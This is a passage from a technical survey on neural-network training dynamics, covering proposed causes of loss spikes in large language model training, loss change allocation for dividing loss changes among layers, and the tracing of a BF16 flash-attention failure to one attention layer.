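The curvature explanation still has to say why a run would cross the limit late. Gao, Fang and colleagues (2026), in *A Mechanism Study of Delayed Loss Spikes in Batch-Normalized Linear Models*, analysed one way for this to happen, in a model simple enough for proofs. The model has a single layer of weights w with batch normalisation. Its prediction depends on the direction of w but not its length, and a learned number α scales the result. For squared loss and suitably standardised data, the part of w that points away from the best solution ŵ changes at each step by the factor

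```
1 − η α ρ / ‖w‖²
```

where ρ is the length of ŵ measured along w. This has the same form as 1 − ηλ, except that the curvature, αρ/‖w‖², changes as α does. Take η = 3, with w and ŵ both of length 1 and nearly aligned. When α is 0.3, the factor is about 0.1 and the error shrinks fast. As the model fits the data, α grows towards 1. At 0.7, the factor is about −1.1 and the direction starts to swing away from the solution, although nobody has changed a setting. Each swing makes w longer, which reduces the curvature until the model settles again.

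Gao and colleagues show that the instability takes longer to appear when w is better aligned with ŵ, so a model that has nearly finished learning can train smoothly for the longest time before it spikes. They present this as one possible way a delayed spike can arise, not as a general explanation. Their result covers full-batch gradient descent on a linear model, which is very different from a transformer trained with Adam.

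### Adam's out-of-date average

β₂ controls how quickly a gradient's contribution decays in v, Adam's running average of squared gradients. The contribution takes 693 steps to halve when β₂ is 0.999 and about 14 when it is 0.95.

When gradients suddenly grow, a long memory in Adam's average of squared gradients, v, makes the steps too large. Suppose a weight's gradient has been steady at 1 and jumps to 10. Ten steps later, the averaged gradient m has reached 6.9. With β₂ at 0.999, √v has only risen to 1.4, so the weight moves almost five times as far per step as before. With β₂ at 0.95, √v has reached 6.4, and the step is only 8% longer than before.

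*Adaptive Preconditioners Trigger Loss Spikes in Adam* (2025) found signs of a slower build-up in a transformer trained with β₂ at 0.999, whose loss spiked seven times. Before each spike, the norm of v̂ shrank by a factor of 0.999003 per step in the embedding layer, which turns tokens (words or pieces of words) into vectors, and in one set of attention weights. That is almost exactly β₂, the rate the formula gives when new gradients add almost nothing to the average. As v̂ shrinks, the preconditioned curvature rises even if the loss surface stays the same. The curvature along the gradient direction then passed the stability limit, and sustained periods above the limit matched all seven spikes. Minibatch noise made brief crossings less informative, so it was difficult to predict the exact step of a spike.

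A layer with tiny gradients can train normally under Adam. But if its gradients have only recently become tiny, Adam gradually lengthens that layer's steps, and the next gradient of ordinary size may push the weights too far. Lowering β₂ made spikes less frequent, which supports this account more strongly than the correlations do because it intervenes directly on the suspected mechanism.

Tian and Paquette used the same setting to cause spikes deliberately. They trained a 1.3-billion-parameter transformer with β₂ at 0.95, then raised it to 0.999, and the second version spiked. They attribute the spikes to noise in the gradient, which arises because each minibatch is a random sample. The noise pushes the weights on a random walk around their average path. If thousands of directions matter about equally, the random pushes average out and the loss stays smooth, but if a few directions are much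 steeper than the rest, the loss surges whenever the walk moves along one of them. This explanation does not require the curvature to change during training.

They demonstrated this with linear regression, whose loss is an exact parabola in every direction. When the sizes of the input features fell off slowly, raising the learning rate made the loss diverge without any spikes. When the sizes fell off steeply, so that a few features dominated, spikes appeared before the run diverged. Noise also changes the stability limit. For SGD with small batches of B examples in this model, the largest stable η satisfies:

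```
(1/B) Σᵢ ηλᵢ / (2 − ηλᵢ) = 1
```

With one example per batch and 1,000 directions of equal curvature λ, the learning rate limit is about 0.002/λ, a thousandth of the usual 2/λ. Tian and Paquette conclude that sharpness alone reveals little about stochastic training, and that the whole distribution of curvatures matters.

To apply this to the transformer, they replaced individual layers with simple quadratic models fitted to measurements at step 21,000, then simulated 1,500 further steps. Simulating one layer takes five seconds on an ordinary processor. Across six feed-forward layers, the simulations showed bumps for the two runs with β₂ at 0.999 and were smoother for the run at 0.95. The simulations did not predict when a spike would come. The bumps moved when the random seed changed, and in the real training only one of the two spiky runs spiked in the first thousand of those steps.

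The simulation also left much of the real behaviour unexplained. In the transformer, the part of the loss change that depends on curvature jumped and stayed high, while the simulated loss rose and fell. The part that depends on the average gradient moved on a scale about 20 times larger, in ways that a quadratic model of one layer cannot reproduce. Tian and Paquette suspect that interactions between layers and higher-order changes in the loss explain the difference. Their method can therefore help identify whether a configuration is prone to spikes, but it provides only weak evidence about which layer started one.

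### Growing logits and rounding errors

A language model's last layer, the output head, multiplies a vector h by a matrix E with one row for each token in the vocabulary. The results are the logits, and the softmax function converts them into probabilities:

```
z = E h,   pᵢ = exp(zᵢ) / Σⱼ exp(zⱼ)
gradient for row i of E = (pᵢ − yᵢ) h
```

Here yᵢ is 1 for the correct token and 0 for every other. The p's and the y's each add up to 1, so the gradients of all the rows add up to zero, and plain gradient descent never moves the average row. Adam does, because it divides each row's gradient by the typical size of that row's gradients so far. If three tokens have gradients of −0.6, 0.5 and 0.1, Adam's first step moves all three by about η, one up and two down, and the average falls by about a third of η. Glentis and colleagues measured very uneven gradient sizes across tokens in the output layer,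 so in practice Adam rescales the rows by very different amounts.

As the average row drifts, it raises or lowers all the logits together. In exact arithmetic this is harmless, because adding the same constant to every logit changes neither the probabilities nor the gradients. But BF16 rounds each logit, and the spacing between the numbers it can represent grows with their size, from 0.5 between 64 and 128 to 2 between 256 and 512. Rounding can therefore move a logit near 300 by up to 1. If two logits round in opposite directions, the ratio between their tokens' probabilities can change by a factor of up to e², or about 7.4.

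*The Role of Quantization in Loss Spikes* (Chen, Somasundaram and colleagues, 2026) tests whether this rounding causes what it calls time-bomb spikes, in which a run looks healthy for most of its length and then deteriorates for good. The paper varies only the precision of the output head in models of 28 million parameters, trained on 16 billion tokens, about 28 times the amount usually considered compute-optimal for that size. Runs failed earliest when everything in the head was stored in BF16, and later with the usual arrangement of BF16 arithmetic and FP32 master weights. When the head was computed in FP32, all five seeds stayed stable to the end.

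The logits also grew in the FP32 runs, so logit growth alone was not enough to cause the failure over this training length. Rounding was also necessary. This result is stronger than the finding that rounding error rose by orders of magnitude before each failure, because some other problem could also make the error rise.

Engineers have several ways to control output logits. Z-loss keeps them from drifting far from zero by adding a small penalty, typically 10⁻⁴ times the square of log Σ exp(z). Mu-centring subtracts the average row from E after every step. Soft-capping, used in Google's Gemma 2 models, limits the size of the logits by passing them through a scaled tanh. Chen and colleagues proposed training the output head with SGD and momentum, which keeps the average row constant, and the rest of the network with AdamW. Z-loss, mu-centring and the change of optimiser each prevented the time-bomb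 failures and kept rounding error small. These results fit the rounding explanation but don't test it separately, because all three remedies also stop the logits from growing.

Similar growth can occur in attention layers, which use another softmax to decide how much each token draws on the others. The standard remedy, QK-Norm, normalises the query and key vectors that determine these weights. Low-precision arithmetic can also destabilise training from inside an attention layer. Chen and colleagues used QK-Norm in every run, so their results concern only the output head. They caused the failures by using learning rates well above normal, and they acknowledge that spikes in larger models under ordinary settings may be different.

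### Spikes in a 375-billion-parameter run

*K2-Horizon* documents spikes in one of the largest openly recorded training runs. The K2 Team trained its 375-billion-parameter model for 450,000 steps in two phases, with new data, a fresh optimiser state and a brief second warmup at the start of phase two. To count spikes on a common scale, the team compared the loss yₜ at each step with its recent history:

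```
mₜ = median loss over the latest 1% of the run
MADₜ = median of |yₛ − mₛ| over the same window
zₜ = (yₜ − mₜ) / (1.4826 · MADₜ)
```

Medians are useful here because a few extreme losses barely affect them. The factor 1.4826 makes the denominator match the standard deviation when fluctuations are normally distributed. A spike begins when z exceeds 5 and ends when z has stayed below 2 for three steps.

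A separate program read the loss every half hour and restarted the run from a saved checkpoint if the loss stayed high for ten steps and went above a higher threshold. Training therefore left abandoned branches as well as the path that led to the final model. In phase one, the detector found 83 spikes on the final path and 184 on abandoned branches. In phase two, it found 71 and 38, respectively. Half of the phase-one spikes on the final path lasted four steps or fewer. One much longer spike, on an abandoned branch, raised the loss from about 0.9 to 5.4 and kept it above 2 for 151 steps. The detector only finds failures that affect the loss. In a later stage of training, this model and the 3.7-billion-parameter one had sharp temporary drops in benchmark scores without a loss spike.

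The team then tested whether the gradient norm predicts spikes. They modelled the chance of a spike starting at a given step, controlling for the time since the last spike or restart and the number of recent spikes. A one-standard-deviation increase in the log gradient norm over the preceding ten steps multiplied the odds of a spike by 1.9 in phase one and 1.8 in phase two. Increases 11 to 100 steps earlier had no measurable effect.

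Those odds are of limited use because spikes are rare. The final path of phase one had about one spike per 2,500 steps. At that rate, even a gradient norm two standard deviations above normal would raise the chance of a spike at the next step to only about 1 in 700, so nearly every alarm would be false. The team also cautions that a rise in the last ten steps may already be part of the spike.

The instability may have built up slowly even though there was no early warning. In the example with a curvature of 21, the instability grew for more than 50 steps before the total gradient norm rose by 10%. Instability in one direction or layer could be even harder to detect in a norm over 375 billion parameters. The lack of warning does show that engineers cannot rely on the total gradient norm to anticipate spikes in a run like this one.

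The timing of spikes may offer more evidence about their cause. The K2 Team's earlier report, *K2-V2* (2025), applied the same score to a 70-billion-parameter model whose learning rate decayed along a cosine curve, and found the vast majority of spikes in the first 40% of training. Most K2-Horizon models kept their learning rate at its peak, and only 43% to 67% of their spikes came in the first 40% of training. The exception was the smallest model, with 0.9 billion parameters. Its learning rate decayed, and 91% of its spikes came in the first 40%.

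The team suspects that the constant learning rate kept the spikes going. This fits the curvature explanation, since halving the learning rate η doubles the curvature limit of 2/η. It fits the other explanations about as well, because a lower learning rate also shrinks Adam's oversized steps and slows the drift of the logits. The models also differed in size, data and architecture, so the comparison is only suggestive.

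### Whether particular batches are to blame

Engineers have long responded to loss spikes by skipping data. While training PaLM, a large language model that Google announced in 2022, the team returned to earlier checkpoints and skipped the batches around each spike. Those batches could set off a spike only in combination with a particular state of the model. Skipping them allowed training to continue, which seemed to implicate the data, but the spikes did not return when the team replayed the same batches from different checkpoints, as Chen and colleagues recount.

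Comparisons between runs on identical data support the same conclusion. Two of the K2-Horizon models, with 3.7 and 36 billion parameters, received the same batches at every step and had the same peak learning rate. The smaller model had 226 spikes, counting those on abandoned branches, and the larger had 33. Tian and Paquette compared two runs that differed only in their random starting weights. The ordinary fluctuations in training loss matched, as expected with identical data, but the spikes occurred at different steps.

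One sequence of failures in phase one of the 375-billion-parameter run is weaker evidence for bad data than it first appears. Near step 199,555, the loss jumped from about 0.9 to about 18. The team restarted from the checkpoint at step 199,500, and the loss spiked again. Over ten restarts, six attempts reached step 199,538, and five of those spiked within the next few steps. The team then restarted from step 196,000, and training passed the same steps without a spike, as did four later restarts from step 199,500.

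If the replays used the same batches in the same order, those batches could not have caused the spike on their own, because the run got past them when it reached them with different weights. If the replays drew new batches, the data did not matter much and the problem was already in the checkpoint. In either case, the saved state was part of the cause. An instability already growing at step 199,500 would also explain why the spike kept returning at nearly the same step, since it would resume from the same size and grow at the same rate after every restart.

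A checkpoint contains both the weights and Adam's running averages. Going further back replaces both, so we can't tell from this episode which was responsible. An engineer could find out by restarting from the same weights with fresh averages, or with the batches in a different order. Spikes returned a few hundred steps after the deeper rollback, and near step 200,520 the program restarted the run from one checkpoint more than forty times before the team went back to an earlier one.

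Chen and colleagues tested batch skipping on models prone to fast spikes, in which the loss rises abruptly and then recovers. Whenever a batch's loss was more than seven standard deviations above its recent average, they skipped the batch and restored the optimiser's state from one or two steps earlier. More spikes soon followed, because skipping had removed the trigger but left the model as unstable as before.

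They also examined the worst prediction during one spike. The model had to complete the word "Commandery" after reading "Command". It gave a logit of 782 to the unrelated ending "ible", and its loss on that token was 610. When the researchers replaced "Command" with a comma and kept the same target, the loss fell to 12.7. Ignoring the 0.2% of tokens with the highest losses removed the visible spikes but made the model learn less well overall. A few tokens can therefore account for most of a spike's height without causing the model's instability.

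Adding gains to the RMSNorm layers worked better. A gain is a learned scale for each value, which RMSNorm usually includes but these models lacked. Chen and colleagues trained five pairs of models. The two models in each pair had the same seed and settings, but only one had gains. All five models without gains had fast spikes, and all five with gains trained smoothly. The missing gains were a counterfactual cause of these spikes, though the comparison doesn't show how gains prevent them. Gains did not prevent the slower time-bomb failures.

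*Every FLOP Counts* describes a method that skips the update when it detects a spike but puts the skipped data back into later batches at random. If the spike persists, the method also lowers the learning rate. The paper reports that this limits the damage and that the model's benchmark scores kept improving, which would be surprising if the data itself were harmful. K2-V2's engineers intervened less often, rolling back only for wide spikes and training through narrow ones.

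### Telling the explanations apart

The explanations differ most clearly in what should happen before a spike and which change should prevent it:

| Suspected cause | What should come first | What should prevent the spike |
|---|---|---|
| Too much curvature for the step size | Preconditioned curvature stays above its limit | A lower learning rate |
| Adam's out-of-date average | v̂ shrinks in some layers, or gradients suddenly grow | A lower β₂ |
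| Output logits and rounding | Logits and rounding error grow over many steps | An FP32 output head, or a remedy that stops logit growth |
| Attention logits | Attention scores grow | QK-Norm |
| Particular batches | The same batches cause a spike from any checkpoint | Removing those batches for good |

Lowering the learning rate is a poor way to distinguish between these explanations, since it should help with every cause in the table except bad batches, and might reduce the effect of those too. Lowering β₂ or computing the output head in FP32 is more informative because each change targets one mechanism.

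Wadell, Bhutani and colleagues (2026) report an unusually broad set of such tests in *Foundation Models for Discovery and Exploration in Chemical Space*. They were training MIST, a family of transformers that process molecules written as text, with LAMB, a relative of Adam designed for large batches. On large datasets, the loss jumped and never recovered. To find the cause, they computed the largest eigenvalue of each weight matrix, a measure of how strongly the matrix can stretch a vector. Immediately after a spike, the spread of these eigenvalues collapsed across the feed-forward matrices but stayed about the same across the attention matrices. The researchers took this to indicate that the intermediate layers had degraded.

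As evidence about location, this is suggestive. The collapse came after the jump in the loss, however, so it could be damage that the spike caused. The reruns are more informative about the cause:

- Switching from BF16 to FP32 made no difference, and the spikes appeared on three types of processor.
- Spikes appeared with several random orders of the data, and the team could not trace them to any particular example.
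- Networks with fewer than ten layers had no spikes.
- A much lower learning rate prevented spikes but left the final loss higher.
- More weight decay delayed them, and smaller batches brought them forward.

Lowering β₂ and moving the normalisation layers to the start of each block stabilised training. The first change implicates the optimiser's memory, and the second suggests that the architecture made the network more vulnerable to instability.

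The FP32 result distinguishes MIST's failures from the time-bomb spikes that Chen and colleagues reported, where higher precision in the output head was enough to keep training stable. Both kinds of failure came later with weight decay and sooner with smaller batches, so testing only those two settings would not distinguish them.

Several explanations remain open for the loss spikes in the 375-billion-parameter K2-Horizon run. Evidence from restarts suggests that bad data alone was not enough to cause them. A long optimiser memory is also a less likely cause, because the run used β₂ = 0.95, the value at which Tian and Paquette's transformer trained normally. The recorded spikes are consistent with excess curvature, noise along a few steep directions, or growing logits combined with BF16 rounding. It would help narrow the list to restart twice from a checkpoint that reliably leads to a spike,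 once with the output head in FP32 and once with a lower learning rate. If only the lower learning rate prevented the spike, rounding in the output head would be an unlikely cause.

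## Dividing the change in loss among layers

A layer's update-to-weight ratio measures how far its weights moved, but not whether the movement lowered the loss. Loss change allocation (LCA), which Lan, Liu and colleagues introduced in *LCA* (2019), measures this by dividing each change in the loss among the weights that moved. A layer's share is the sum of its weights' shares. It is negative if the layer's movement lowered the loss ("helping") and positive if it raised the loss ("hurting"). A ranking of layers by gradient norm, such as one computed on misclassified images, does not show whether a layer helped or hurt.

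### The path integral

Dividing a walker's change in altitude between eastward and northward movement works the same way. Over a very short stretch, the change is the eastward slope times the distance moved east, plus the northward slope times the distance moved north. Adding up each part over the whole walk gives two totals, which together equal the change in altitude. For a network, the loss takes the place of altitude and every weight is a direction:

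```
L(θ_T) − L(θ₀) = ∫ ∇L(θ) · dθ = Σᵢ ∫ (∂L/∂θᵢ) dθᵢ
```

The integrals follow the path of the weights from their starting values θ₀ to their final values θ_T. The first equality is the fundamental theorem of calculus. The second splits the dot product into one term per weight, so the shares add up exactly to the change in loss. A weight gets no share if it has a gradient but doesn't move, or if it moves only where its gradient is zero.

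In practice, training jumps from one set of weights to the next, so a program has to approximate the integral over each jump. The first-order estimate multiplies the gradient at the start of the step by the movement:

```
shareᵢ ≈ ∂L/∂θᵢ (θₜ) · (θₜ₊₁,ᵢ − θₜ,ᵢ)
```

These estimates don't add up to the true change, because the gradient changes during the step.

### A network with two weights

Consider two layers with one weight each, a and b. The network multiplies an input of 1 by both weights and should output 1, so the loss is ½(ab − 1)². With a = 2 and b = 0.1, the output is 0.2 and the loss is 0.32. The derivatives are:

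```
∂L/∂a = b(ab − 1) = −0.08
∂L/∂b = a(ab − 1) = −1.6
```

One step of gradient descent with a learning rate of 0.1 raises a by 0.008 and b by 0.16. The loss falls to 0.114, a change of −0.206. The first-order shares are −0.08 × 0.008 = −0.0006 for a and −1.6 × 0.16 = −0.256 for b. Together they overstate the fall by a quarter because the estimate uses b's initial derivative of −1.6 throughout, although that derivative shrinks to −0.96 by the end of the step.

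Lan and colleagues correct for this with a fourth-order Runge-Kutta method, which here amounts to Simpson's rule. It averages the gradients at the start, middle and end of the step, counting the middle one four times:

| Point in the step | Counts for | Derivative for a | Derivative for b |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start: a = 2, b = 0.1 | 1/6 | −0.080 | −1.600 |
| Middle: a = 2.004, b = 0.18 | 4/6 | −0.115 | −1.281 |
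| End: a = 2.008, b = 0.26 | 1/6 | −0.124 | −0.960 |
| Average | | −0.111 | −1.281 |
| Average × movement | | −0.0009 | −0.2049 |

The shares now add up to −0.2058, the true change. If the error is still too large in a real network, the program splits the step into smaller pieces.

In this example, b gets 99.6% of the credit, but only because a is large. The derivative for b contains a as a factor, so b gets roughly a²/b² = 400 times as much credit as a. If a had started at 0.5 instead of 2, one step would have lowered the loss by only 0.024, about a ninth as much. Most of the progress therefore depended on the starting value of a, even though a gets only 0.4% of the credit. If both weights had started at 0.447, the network's initial output and loss would have been the same, but the weights would have shared the credit equally.

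A weight's share is what its movement contributed to the change in loss, given where the other weights were. A counterfactual effect is the difference between the actual run and a run with something changed, so its size depends on the change. Holding the weight a still for this one step would have left the loss 0.001 higher, which is close to a's share. Starting a at 0.5 would have left the loss about 0.18 higher.

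### How curvature distorts first-order shares

The first-order error can be much larger than in the two-weight example. Lan and colleagues trained ResNet-20, a 20-layer residual network, with SGD on the CIFAR-10 photographs. The first-order estimate overstated the total fall in loss by about 1,190%, while the Runge-Kutta error was 0.03%. Across all their networks, first-order errors ranged from 75% to 4,250%, and the Runge-Kutta error never exceeded 0.3%.

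The parabola used earlier to explain loss spikes also shows what goes wrong. For L = ½λx² and a step of gradient descent:

```
first-order estimate = −ηλ²x²
true change          = −ηλ²x² (1 − ηλ/2)
```

At the stability limit, where ηλ = 2, the loss doesn't change, but the first-order estimate still shows a fall. Beyond the limit, the loss rises and the estimate shows an even larger fall. First-order shares are therefore a poor tool for investigating a spike caused by curvature.

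The error may also distort how credit is divided. In *Does SGD Really Happen in Tiny Subspaces?* (2024), Song, Ahn and Yun trained three small networks with SGD until a few directions of very high curvature held over 95% of the gradient's length. First-order shares would give these directions about nine-tenths of the credit, since the expected credit under SGD is proportional to the squared gradient. But the loss stopped falling when they restricted the updates to those directions, and it fell as fast as before when they removed those directions from the updates. *Worker Disagreement Reveals Sharp Directions in Local SGD* (2026) reports the same pattern when several machines train separate copies of a network and periodically average them.

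Song and colleagues suggest that the loss is shaped like a steep-sided valley whose floor slopes gently downwards. Minibatch noise keeps pushing the weights up the sides, and the gradient keeps pulling them back. The first-order estimate counts the decrease in loss as the weights return but omits the increase as noise pushes them up, which is a second-order effect. An accurate integral includes both, and over many steps they nearly cancel. If some layers contain more of the steep directions than others, first-order shares could misrank the layers as well as overstate the total decrease.

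### Which loss to measure, and at what cost

Training follows minibatch gradients, but Lan and colleagues measure the loss on the whole training set. They chose the training set over a validation set to study training separately from generalisation. Comparing a layer's share of the change in loss on the two sets could help identify layers that overfit.

Using the same minibatch for the update and the measurement would take much less computation, but it biases the result. Under plain SGD, each weight moves against its own derivative on that minibatch, so its first-order share of the change in loss there can never be positive, and every layer would appear to reduce the loss at every step.

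Benzing (2020) calculated the size of this bias in *Unifying Regularisation Methods for Continual Learning*. Suppose a weight's derivative on the whole training set is g and the minibatch adds random noise σ. With a learning rate of 1, the expected credit should be g², but reusing the minibatch gives g² plus the variance of σ. If g is 1 and the noise has a standard deviation of 2, the estimate averages 5 instead of 1.

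Benzing studied Synaptic Intelligence, a method from *Continual Learning Through Synaptic Intelligence* (2017) that scores weights with the same kind of path integral to decide which to protect when a network learns a new task. The bias in these scores was five to six times as large as the rest of the estimate. Benzing also tested the bias alone as a score, and it protected old tasks at least as well as the original, so a score can be useful without measuring what it was designed to measure. *Affect and Effect* (2026) found a similar inflation in networks trained on brain recordings, where the integral grew as smaller batches made the gradients noisier.

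Benzing removes the sampling bias by computing the gradient on a second, independent minibatch, which gave nearly the same totals as the full training set. The error from curvature remains.

The full method requires a lot of computation. ResNet-20 has only about 273,000 weights, but each step took 18 to 20 seconds of gradient calculations on one graphics processor. At that rate, the 5,000 steps of the run take more than a day. The computation per gradient grows with the training set, which rules out the exact method for large language models.

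### Helping and hurting in networks that train

Lan and colleagues applied LCA to four networks. A three-layer fully connected network and a small convolutional network called LeNet classified MNIST digits. ResNet-20 and the nine-layer convolutional network AllCNN classified CIFAR-10 images. All four trained successfully, so the results don't cover failed runs.

In an average step, only 50% to 58% of the weights that had any effect helped lower the loss. For ResNet-20 with SGD, it was 50.7%, and the share stayed near half in every layer. Most weights helped in about half of the steps, partly because they were swinging back and forth across a valley in the loss. A weight helps on its way to the bottom, then hurts when momentum carries it up the other side. So a snapshot in which nearly half the weights are hurting is not a sign of a fault.

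Over a whole run, every layer in both MNIST networks trained with SGD reduced the loss on net, but the first and last layers of ResNet-20 consistently increased it across ten runs. The pattern depended on the optimiser as well as the network. AllCNN's last layer increased the loss with SGD, but none of its layers did with Adam.

Layers also tended to make their largest contributions at the same steps. For each layer of the fully connected network, Lan and colleagues picked out the 20 steps at which its share dipped lowest. Twelve of the 20 coincided across all three layers. When they repeated this for each digit separately, an average of 9.4 steps coincided, compared with 0.4 after they randomly shifted each layer's record by up to two steps. The layers of ResNet-20 were also synchronized, but less completely. The timing of an improvement may therefore be of little use in identifying which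 layer produced it.

### Freezing the layers that hurt

If a layer's movement raises the loss, stopping the movement might lower it. Lan and colleagues tried this on three hurting layers by freezing them, which means keeping their weights at their random starting values:

| Frozen layer | Effect on the other layers | Final training loss |
|---|---|---|
| ResNet-20, first | The next two helped less | No better |
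| ResNet-20, last | Neighbouring layers helped less, but not enough to cancel the gain | Better |
| AllCNN, last | | Worse |

The first layer of ResNet-20 lowered the loss for a few hundred steps and then began to raise it. Freezing the layer at that point did not improve the final loss, because the other layers again offset the gain. A positive share thus predicted the result of freezing in only one of the three cases.

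Random noise can't explain why a layer would increase the loss on average, since minibatch gradients point in the right direction on average. Lan and colleagues proposed that the last layer of ResNet-20 lags behind the others. With momentum m, an update uses gradient information that is on average m/(1 − m) steps old, or nine steps at the usual m = 0.9. During those steps, changes in the other layers alter the shape of the loss valley that the last layer is crossing.

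To test this, they lowered the last layer's momentum so that its delay fell from nine steps to zero, and left the other layers at 0.9. The last layer went from hurting to helping a great deal, and its share changed almost linearly with the delay. Lower momentum also shortens the steps, but that alone probably doesn't explain the large improvement, because cutting the last layer's learning rate tenfold had about the same effect on the shares as freezing it. As the last layer helped more, the others did worse, and its neighbours eventually began to hurt.

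### Machine translation and later versions

In *Understanding Learning Dynamics for Neural Machine Translation*, Zhu, Li and colleagues (2020) applied LCA to transformers trained to translate between German and English. They used first-order shares and drew a fresh minibatch for each measurement, which only doubled the training time. To check the sampling, they ran the exact calculation on 10,000 sentences. The two rankings of the network's parts had a rank correlation of 0.905, where 1 would mean identical order. This supports the sampling, but is little evidence about the error from curvature if both calculations were first-order.

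The last layers of the encoder, which processes the source sentence, and of the decoder, which produces the translation, contributed most to the fall in loss. The encoder's first layer also contributed a lot, while the word embeddings contributed very little. These figures are averages per weight, so a large group such as the embeddings can have a low average and still contribute a lot in total. Embeddings of frequent words contributed far more than those of rare words, and the paper offers this as an explanation of why rare words are hard to translate. But rare words make up little of the training loss, so their embeddings would contribute little to its fall even if the network learned to translate them perfectly.

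*Hidden Breakthroughs in Language Model Training* (Kangaslahti, Rosenfeld and Saphra, 2025) introduces POLCA, a more recent version of LCA that replaces individual weights with directions of high curvature, adds a second-order correction, and computes the shares for each training example. The paper tests POLCA on a nine-million-parameter transformer learning to add three-digit numbers. Grouping examples by their loss curves did not isolate the skill of carrying a digit. In the best group, 51% of examples involved a carry, compared with 79% for groups based on LCA and 97% for groups based on POLCA. POLCA also found sudden improvements on some examples while the overall loss was flat, so a stalled loss curve doesn't prove that nothing is changing. POLCA has been tried only on small models.

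In *LIRA*, Wang, Li and colleagues (2026) use similar quantities to decide where a network needs more capacity. Their method builds on low-rank adaptation (LoRA), which fine-tunes a network by adding to each weight matrix the product of two narrow matrices, whose width is the rank. They estimate each layer's effect on the loss from its gradient, movement and curvature, then give more rank to layers with large effects. They ignore the sign because they take a large effect in either direction to show that the loss is sensitive to the layer. LIRA therefore gives a hurting layer more rank if its effect is large, whereas Lan and colleagues would consider freezing it. LIRA's average score on six language tasks was about 86.0, compared with 84.6 when all layers had equal rank.

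Allocating capacity by importance doesn't always work. *When Gradient Importance Lies* (2026) reports that under GRPO, a reinforcement-learning method, giving layers ranks proportional to their gradient-based importance scored 4.5 points lower than giving them equal ranks. It scored 2.5 points higher than assigning ranks at random, so the importance measure may have identified the layers that mattered but not how much rank to give them. The confidence intervals overlapped, so the result is only suggestive.

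### From raising the loss to being at fault

An engineer who finds a layer with a large positive share may conclude that the layer is at fault. That conclusion needs four premises:

1. The layer's share is positive however one reasonably computes it.
2. If the layer had not moved, the other layers would have behaved much as they did.
3. The layer's effect on the loss appears when the layer moves.
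4. The reason for the harmful movement lies in the layer itself.

The total change in loss between two points is the same for every path, but how it is divided depends on the path. Suppose the two-weight network goes from a = b = 0 to a = b = 1, and its loss falls from 0.5 to 0. If the weights move one at a time, the second to move gets all the credit, because the derivative with respect to each weight is zero while the other weight is zero. If they move together, each gets half, which is also the average over the two orders (the idea behind Shapley values). If b first goes to −1, then a goes to 1, and b finally goes to 1, a's share is +1.5 and b's is −2. The weight a now appears to have hurt, although the start and end points are the same.

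LCA follows the path of the actual training run, which is a good reason to prefer it to methods that use a hypothetical path. *Restoring without Forgetting* (2026), for example, uses the straight line from a baseline network to the final one for image-restoration networks. LCA still involves some choice of path, because the optimiser jumps between points and LCA fills in a straight line for each jump. Following the training run also means that each layer's share depends on the route as well as the layer.

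A more serious problem in practice is that layers can compensate for one another. In the two-weight network, b gets nearly all the credit for the first step, but training would succeed even with b fixed at 0.1, because the other weight would slowly climb to 10, shrinking the error by 0.1% per step. Similarly, freezing the first layer of ResNet-20 removed its harmful share but did not improve the network, because the other layers then reduced the loss less.

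LCA can miss the layer responsible for a delayed harm, because it assigns each change in loss to the weights moving at that step. If a layer's early movement puts the network on a worse course, the resulting harm may appear thousands of steps later in the shares of other layers. In *Learning Less Is More*, Zhu, Li and colleagues (2026) found an effect of this kind in a 270-million-parameter language model. For roughly the first 3% to 12% of training, they cut the learning rate to a quarter for the query and key weights in the upper half of the network. The final perplexity (the exponential of the loss) fell from 26.8 to 26.3, and the model reached the original final loss with 13% less data. Halving the learning rate for the whole network raised perplexity to 31.4, so the benefit didn't come from slower training in general.

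The same experiments show why it is hard to attribute the fault to one layer. Slowing the upper attention weights improved perplexity by 0.59 in the run used to compare designs. After the researchers replaced the feed-forward layers with a gated design, which multiplies two signals, slowing the attention weights improved perplexity by only 0.11. The harm depended on both parts of the network, and changing either one reduced it. In ResNet-20, the last layer stopped hurting training when its momentum changed, so the problem there was its timing relative to the other layers.

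A positive share can still be a reason to rerun training with that layer frozen or its learning rate reduced. The runs are best compared by the whole network's loss over several seeds, because freezing a layer makes its own share zero whether or not it was harming training.

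## A failure traced to one attention layer

Freezing a suspect layer changes what the other layers learn, so the result is hard to interpret. A cleaner test lets the layer keep learning and only makes its arithmetic more accurate. Qiu and Yao (2025), in *Why Low-Precision Transformer Training Fails*, used tests of this kind to trace a long-standing failure to the second layer of a language model, and then to a rounding step inside that layer.

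### The failure and the replayed batches

An attention layer multiplies each token's vector by three weight matrices to get a query, a key and a value. With these as the rows of Q, K and V, it computes:

```
S = α Q Kᵀ         scores
P = softmax(S)     attention weights; each row adds up to 1
O = P V            output
```

Here α is a constant. Row T of P determines how much token T draws on each of the other tokens. A layer does this in several parallel heads, each with its own weights.

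For a sequence of 1,024 tokens, S and P each have over a million entries per head. The flash attention algorithm computes the same output in blocks without storing S or P in full, so its memory use grows in proportion to the sequence length rather than its square. During backpropagation, it recomputes P one block at a time.

Starting in 2023, users of nanoGPT, a program for training small language models, reported that training GPT-2 models with flash attention and BF16 failed. The loss fell normally for several thousand steps and then exploded. Switching to standard attention or to FP32 prevented the failure but made training less efficient, and nobody explained the cause for over two years.

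Qiu and Yao reproduced the failure in a GPT-2 model with 12 layers and 12 heads per layer. They recorded the batches from a run that failed and fed them to every later run in the same order. Otherwise, a modified version might have trained successfully only because it received a different sequence of data. Replaying the batches also let them compare gradients in high and low precision at the same point in training. However, they narrowed down the cause using only one sequence of batches.

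### From twelve layers to one

Processing in blocks is the most distinctive feature of flash attention, so Qiu and Yao tested it first. They set the block size to the sequence length, so there was only one block. The loss still exploded, so they ruled out block processing as the cause and used this simpler version from then on.

They then looked for a layer with an abnormal spectral norm. The spectral norm of a matrix is the largest factor by which it can stretch a vector. It can reveal a change that barely affects the ordinary norm. Suppose a matrix stretches each of 768 perpendicular directions by a factor of 1, and training raises one of those factors to 10. The spectral norm rises tenfold, but the ordinary norm rises by only 6%.

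In attention layers, the spectral norm also limits the size of the scores. *Rank-Aware Spectral Bounds on Attention Logits for Stable Low-Precision Training* (2026) proves that, when a normalisation layer fixes the length of the input vectors:

```
largest |score| ≤ ‖W_Q W_Kᵀ‖ · d / √d_h
```

The double bars mean the spectral norm, W_Q and W_K are the query and key weights, d is the length of a token's vector and d_h is the length of a query. For this GPT-2 model, d is 768 and d_h is 64, so each unit of spectral norm raises the bound on the scores by 96. A high spectral norm is a reason to inspect a layer, but the layer's scores may be well below the bound.

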